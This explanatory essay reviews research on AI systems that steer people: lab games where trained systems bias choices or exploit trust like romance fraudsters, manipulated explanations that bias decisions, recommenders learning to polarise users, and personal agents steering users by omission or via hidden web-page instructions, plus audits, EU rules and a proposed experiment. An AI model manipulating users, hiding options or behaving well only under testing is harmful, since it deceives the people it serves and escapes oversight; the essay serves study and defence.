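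In one game, players repeatedly chose between two squares and earned a cent for each smiley face. Before each choice, the system decided which squares would pay. It was trained to make players prefer one of them, the target square, but had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each. Its training used an imitation of human players built from data on 484 people. When the system played 157 other people, they chose the target square 70% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from players with no preference.

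The system first rewarded the target square often. Once a player had settled on it, the system assigned the other square's rewards to moments when the player was unlikely to choose that square, so the player never saw them. If the player switched to the other square, the system briefly rewarded the target more often. This strategy depended on an accurate model of how people choose. A version trained against a standard mathematical model of learning got the model that imitated people to choose the target only 58% of the time.

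The system changed 20 of every 50 choices that would otherwise have gone the other way, a persuasion rate of 40% per choice. This effect is large, but an operator who cared about one particular choice would still have failed three times in ten.

In another game, which tested attention, players had to press a key when a common symbol appeared and do nothing when a rare one did. The system chose when the rare symbol would appear, but had to use it in a tenth of the 350 trials. The 139 players made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the order was random. This version of the system received no data on players' responses, so its success came from a general human weakness and doesn't show whether feedback would help.

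The remaining game is the closest to real manipulation. In each of ten rounds, the player received 20 units of money and could hand some to a partner. The researchers tripled that amount, and the partner decided how much to return. When the steering system played the partner and was trained to earn as much as possible, it returned generous amounts at first, then cut them sharply, and returned nothing in the last round. It earned significantly more than a partner that returned random amounts. Nobody had programmed the system with this strategy, which resembles the way romance fraudsters build trust before exploiting it. A version trained to make the earnings equal left a smaller gap between the two players, so the same method can also serve a harmless aim.

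### How much the feedback adds

Other researchers have since got much the same result in the game with two squares. *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* (2025) describes a competition in which academic teams designed reward schedules for the game. According to Technion UK (2025), more than 3,000 people took part, and the most effective schedule fixed in advance relied on a computational model of choice called CATIE. An adaptive entry did better. Players chose its target square 69.8% of the time, according to *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* (Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem, 2025).

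The algorithm used handwritten rules and no neural network. It rewarded the target square in a regular pattern as long as the player kept choosing that square, and interrupted the pattern when the player tried the other one. Players seemed to enjoy working out the pattern, though they earned no more than they would have by choosing at random.

The competition tests fairly directly whether feedback helps, because only some entries could react to players. The two versions of the adaptive algorithm beat the best fixed schedule by somewhere between 2 and 8 percentage points. The team's own best fixed schedule reached about 64%, according to *Behind RaCaS*, an account by a team member. So a good fixed schedule achieved about 14 of the 20 points above chance, and the adaptive algorithm added about 6. Some of those 6 may come from the different psychological idea the adaptive algorithm used, rather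 than from feedback.

Players' preference for the target square grew through most of the game, which fits the premise that influence builds up. But the game lasted only 100 choices, so it is weak evidence about whether the growth would continue for months.

The averages also hide large differences between people. Some players chose the target square almost every time, while others hardly favoured it. *Attractor Inversion* (George, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) studied steering in the two-square and attention games and classed 36% of people as resistant. Susceptibility correlated at −0.60 with a measure of how people made choices before the steering began, which would let an operator pick better targets. But if the researchers measured susceptibility as a change from the starting point, some of this correlation would arise automatically, because people who start furthest from the target behaviour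 have the most room to move.

Li and Yin (2024), in *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, used a similar method on more realistic judgements, such as whether a defendant would reoffend. Participants saw an AI's recommendation and an explanation of which facts had counted most. They modelled how people responded to these explanations, using data from only 42 to 80 people per task, and then altered the explanations to push new participants towards decisions biased against a particular group. The recommendations stayed the same, but the participants' decisions became significantly less fair, and most participants noticed nothing odd. The system adapted each explanation to the case, not to the participant, which is evidence that a model of people in general can be enough to bias them.

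All these experiments gave the operator advantages it would rarely have elsewhere. In the game with two squares, players had no reason to prefer either one, and the system controlled every reward and saw the result within seconds. A wrong choice cost a cent, and nobody else could tell the player which square was better. Someone deciding whether to leave a job already has preferences, has a lot to lose, and will probably talk to a friend about it.

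### Recommenders that might learn to change their users

A company might build a steering system by accident. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, pointed out that a recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks can raise its score by making better predictions or by making its users more predictable. It can do the latter by changing users' interests or driving away those who are hard to predict.

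A recommender trained only on the next click is not rewarded for changing what a user will like next month. Training that rewards results over a longer period removes this protection. Krueger and colleagues showed that it can disappear even when each recommender learns only from immediate results, if an outer process keeps copying the ones that perform best over time. On their simulated news site, this copying made users' interests drift sooner and further.

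Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, simulated a strategy that a recommender might learn. Their recommender could show a user 30 political articles, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and earned a reward for every click. One of the five simulated users had a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking on a centrist or right-wing one. Drawing on studies of social media, the researchers also made the simulated users keener on articles from their own side after they saw articles from the opposing side.

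With left-wing users, the recommender used roughly the first quarter of the session to learn what they liked. It then showed them mostly right-wing articles, which they seldom clicked on but which made them more left-wing. In the second half, it got clicks by showing them left-wing articles. It did the reverse with right-wing users.

A rough calculation shows why this can increase total clicks. If the recommender shows the left-wing user only left-wing articles, and the user's interests stay the same, the expected total is 12 clicks. Suppose it instead shows eight right-wing articles, and these raise the chance of a click on a left-wing article to 75%, the maximum in the simulation. The recommender then gets about one click from those eight articles and 16 or 17 from the other 22, for a total of about 17.

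In the simulation, a much cruder policy earned similar rewards by choosing articles at random for the first third of the session and then sticking with the most successful source. The recommender still learned the polarising strategy each time the researchers retrained it, so a company could end up with such a strategy even when a harmless one would be almost as profitable.

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, found that even a short-sighted recommender pushed simulated users' preferences towards a single point, though less strongly than one trained on long-term engagement. They proposed using past user data to predict such shifts before releasing a recommender, and penalising it for moving preferences away from where they would have gone under random recommendations. Both steps worked in their simulation.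 They noted that nobody had yet measured how much recommenders manipulate preferences in practice.

These studies establish that the incentive exists and that ordinary learning algorithms can find it. But the researchers wrote the rules for how the simulated users change, so the results are not evidence that real people would respond the same way. Liu and colleagues' experiments with real YouTube videos give reason to doubt this, because slanted recommendations had no consistent effect on people's opinions.

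*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a large field experiment that comes closer to showing the loop in real users. A platform ran a temporary campaign, meant to do social good, that changed what people engaged with. The recommender learned from that behaviour and rearranged their feeds, and people remained more engaged after the campaign ended. So a short intervention can have lasting effects if an adaptive system learns from the behaviour it changes. But the lasting change was in use of the platform, and the recommender may have discovered existing interests instead of creating new ones.

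### Whether trying again works

Repeated attempts help an operator a great deal if each has the same independent chance of working, but they don't help at all if anyone who resists the first attempt will resist the rest. The truth could also lie in between, with some people easier to move than others but nobody completely immune. The table shows the share of people who would give in within eight attempts in each case, assuming a quarter give in to the first. If the attempts are independent, for example, that share is 1 − 0.75⁸, or 90%.

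| Assumption | Give in to the first attempt | Have given in after eight attempts | Give in to the eighth attempt, among those who resisted seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone has a fresh 25% chance | 25% | 90% | 25% |
| Half have a 45% chance, half a 5% chance | 25% | 66% | 6% |
| A quarter are persuadable, the rest immune | 25% | 25% | 0% |

To tell these possibilities apart, researchers would have to keep trying to steer the people who had resisted and record whether the success rate fell, as the last column shows.

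The hospital phishing study suggests that each new attempt has a fresh chance of working, because the share of employees who had clicked at least once grew almost as fast as it would if the result of each email were independent of the others. The emails differed from month to month, so people who ignored one may have fallen for another because it concerned something they were expecting. Changing the approach therefore probably helps more than repeating it.

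Other evidence points to lasting differences between people. When chatbots argued for and against conspiracy theories, the most susceptible quarter of participants moved more than twice as far as the least susceptible. Hidden arguments about basic income had no increasing effect on the average user over eight weeks. The mixed assumption therefore seems the most realistic, with clicks and other careless mistakes closer to having a fresh chance of success with each attempt, and political commitments closer to immunity. No study has followed the same people through repeated attempts to get them to do something costly.

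Each attempt also risks alerting the target. If each attempt has an independent 25% chance of working on any given person, but each failure carries a 20% chance that the person cuts off contact, up to eight attempts would succeed with 61% of people, compared with 90% if nobody cut off contact.

### Who could put the parts together

A large social media platform already has most of the parts of a combined system, though it has less data on what users say to their families or do at work than on what they do in the app.

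A state may be able to locate someone through camera networks and legal powers to demand data, but to influence them it would still need a channel, such as fake accounts, a human agent or a platform's cooperation.

Personal agents, AI systems that carry out tasks for a user, combine more of the parts in a single product. Fortune reported in December 2026 that OpenAI's agents, called Dots, can browse the web without being asked, send email and make purchases through accounts the user connects. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts for its competing agent, Muse, in a month and a half.

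An agent like this can identify its user without face recognition, and it may not need to infer private traits if it can read the user's email and calendar. It also has the user's attention, which campaign chatbots rarely get. If it persuaded people at the rate implied by the petition experiment, it would move 25% of those who would not otherwise have acted. This is an upper estimate, because that experiment used open conversations about a cause, and the hidden arguments about basic income had much less effect even on the people they reached.

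The agent may not need to argue. Suppose a user asks it to find a dentist, and it picks three out of 20, all from a chain that pays the operator. The user can choose freely among the three and will still end up at the chain. If the agent books the appointment itself, the operator doesn't have to influence the user's choice. Personal data add little to persuasion in experiments, but they could be very useful here, because the agent could use them to predict when the user is busy and least likely to check what it does.

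An AI agent can most easily steer a person through decisions that the person is happy to delegate. It can buy the wrong printer, but it cannot vote or end a friendship on its user's behalf. It can still influence such decisions indirectly, for example by leaving an invitation out of its summary of the day's email.

The operator could be someone other than the company that built the agent. An employer might provide the agent, or a criminal might take over the account or hide instructions in a web page that the agent reads.

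None of this is evidence that OpenAI or Meta steers its users, or that any state has assembled such a system. The documented cases used only some of its parts. Nobody measured whether the fake accounts that Anthropic exposed changed anyone's behaviour, and the Zurich team's AI on Reddit did not adapt to any one person over months.

### What would get in the way

Feedback from one person is scarce. Suppose one approach works on a target 50% of the time and another works 55% of the time. An operator using a conventional test would need about 1,600 attempts with each to tell which works better. That would take about a month if the behaviour is a click and an app observes 100 a day, but about 60 years if it is a decision the target makes once a week. Pooling data from similar people is faster but shows only what works on average.

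It is also hard to tell from the outcome of a long conversation which step mattered. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) addresses this problem by training a persuasive AI on simulated people and measuring their state of mind after every turn, as well as whether they finally agreed. The AI became more persuasive and kept its advantage with simulated people based on other models. An operator cannot measure a real person's state of mind this way, so it would have to depend on the simulations being accurate. Dezfouli and colleagues' steering system also did somewhat worse on people than on the imitation of them (70% against 76%), even in a game with only two options.

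Competing influences and the freedom to stop using an agent also protect people. A target who gets advice elsewhere can discover that the agent left out 17 dentists. But leaving becomes harder as the agent accumulates years of instructions and connected accounts, and a careful operator may give the target no reason to leave.

Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that distort people's behaviour by using subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques, or by exploiting weaknesses due to age, disability or social or economic situation. As Akbulut and colleagues point out, the bans cover only practices that cause or are likely to cause "significant harm". Steering someone to a more expensive dentist would probably not qualify. For manipulative techniques, a regulator also has to show that the person made a decision they would not otherwise have made, which is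 hard to prove in an individual case.

The Act's biometric bans would hinder an operator that wanted to track people when they are away from their devices. They cover building face recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the internet or security cameras, and using biometric data to infer characteristics such as political opinions or sexual orientation. Police may use live face recognition in public places only for certain serious purposes. However, criminals will ignore the Act, and it does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it exempts some of the operators with the strongest motives.

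Some developers test their models for manipulation before release. Google DeepMind has added an exploratory threshold for harmful manipulation to its safety framework. King says it is meant to identify models that someone could misuse to systematically change beliefs and behaviour in direct conversations, in ways that could lead to severe harm. The company bases its tests on experiments by Akbulut and colleagues. King cautions that behaviour in the laboratory does not necessarily predict behaviour elsewhere, and says the company plans to study agents next.

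That extension matters because a test of conversations would miss an agent that steers its user by leaving things out. Counting manipulative tactics is not enough either, since Akbulut and colleagues found that how often a model used them did not consistently predict how much it influenced people. Williams and colleagues showed in simulation that a model can also behave well with almost everyone and manipulate only a few users. Testing before release cannot show what an operator will later instruct the model to do.

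Auditors could look for steering in the records of a working system. George and colleagues propose fitting a small model to each user's choices and checking whether the user's responses to rewards drift outside the normal range. This might expose a manipulative reward schedule, but the operator usually holds the records, and people's habits change for many reasons unrelated to manipulation.

### An experiment that would test the combination

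Researchers cannot ethically have an AI try to ruin someone's finances, but they could test the whole loop on harmless actions, such as visiting a particular park, joining a library or trying a new recipe.

About 1,500 adults would use a personal agent for three months. They would agree beforehand that it might try to influence some harmless choices, without knowing which. For each person, the researchers would list a dozen actions and pick one at random as the target, because an operator who chose the target could pick something the person was about to do anyway. Before the first attempt, the system would record its estimate of how likely each person was to perform the target action, both with and without its influence.

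The researchers would randomly divide participants into five groups of 300:

- one whose agent made no attempt to influence them
- one whose agent made a fixed series of eight attempts
- one whose agent made a fixed series based on their personal data
- one whose agent adapted each attempt to their earlier responses
- one whose agent adapted its attempts and also used their personal data

Half of each group would also have an independent assistant to ask for a second opinion. The researchers would check what participants did outside the app, for example through library records they had agreed to share, and check again three months later.

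Groups of 300 would be enough to detect a rise from 20% to 30% in the share of people who performed the target action. If adapting to feedback added only 5 percentage points, about what it added in the game with two squares, each group would need about 1,100 people. The results would also show whether the success rate fell among people who had already resisted several attempts, and whether the system's predictions about named individuals came true.

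An independent ethics committee would approve every action on the list and could stop the experiment. The researchers would exclude people in crisis and let anyone leave with full pay. Afterwards they would tell participants exactly what the agent had tried to do and let them withdraw their data. Akbulut and colleagues used a video, a written explanation and a compulsory quiz to make sure participants in their own experiment understood how it had misled them.

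The warning at the start would probably make participants more suspicious than ordinary users, so the experiment might understate the effect. Using harmless actions would bias the result the other way, because people have little reason to refuse them. The researchers could measure part of this second bias by varying the effort required, from a two-minute form to a whole Saturday morning, and seeing how quickly the agent's success rate fell as the effort increased.
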